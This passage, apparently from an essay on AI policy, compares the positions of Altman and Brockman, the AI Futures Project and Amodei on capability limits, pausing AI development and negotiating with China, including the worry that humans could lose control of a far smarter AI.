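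On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each lab proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. If they are right, a careful lab could win the race, solve alignment as people usually define it, and still lose control.

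Lifland and the AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, because they think learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will take many years, far longer than any American lead would last. The pause would be partly to show China that the United States is serious, and they would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

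So even these critics keep the race argument, but as a last resort. While governments look for an agreement, Amodei would keep building and the critics would pause. If American labs are 6 to 12 months ahead, a pause of a few months would use up only part of that lead, and the talks would show whether China was willing to slow down. Amodei's approach keeps the whole lead, but gives China less reason to believe that the United States would ever stop. By early December, eleven weeks after his first essay, neither approach had become law.
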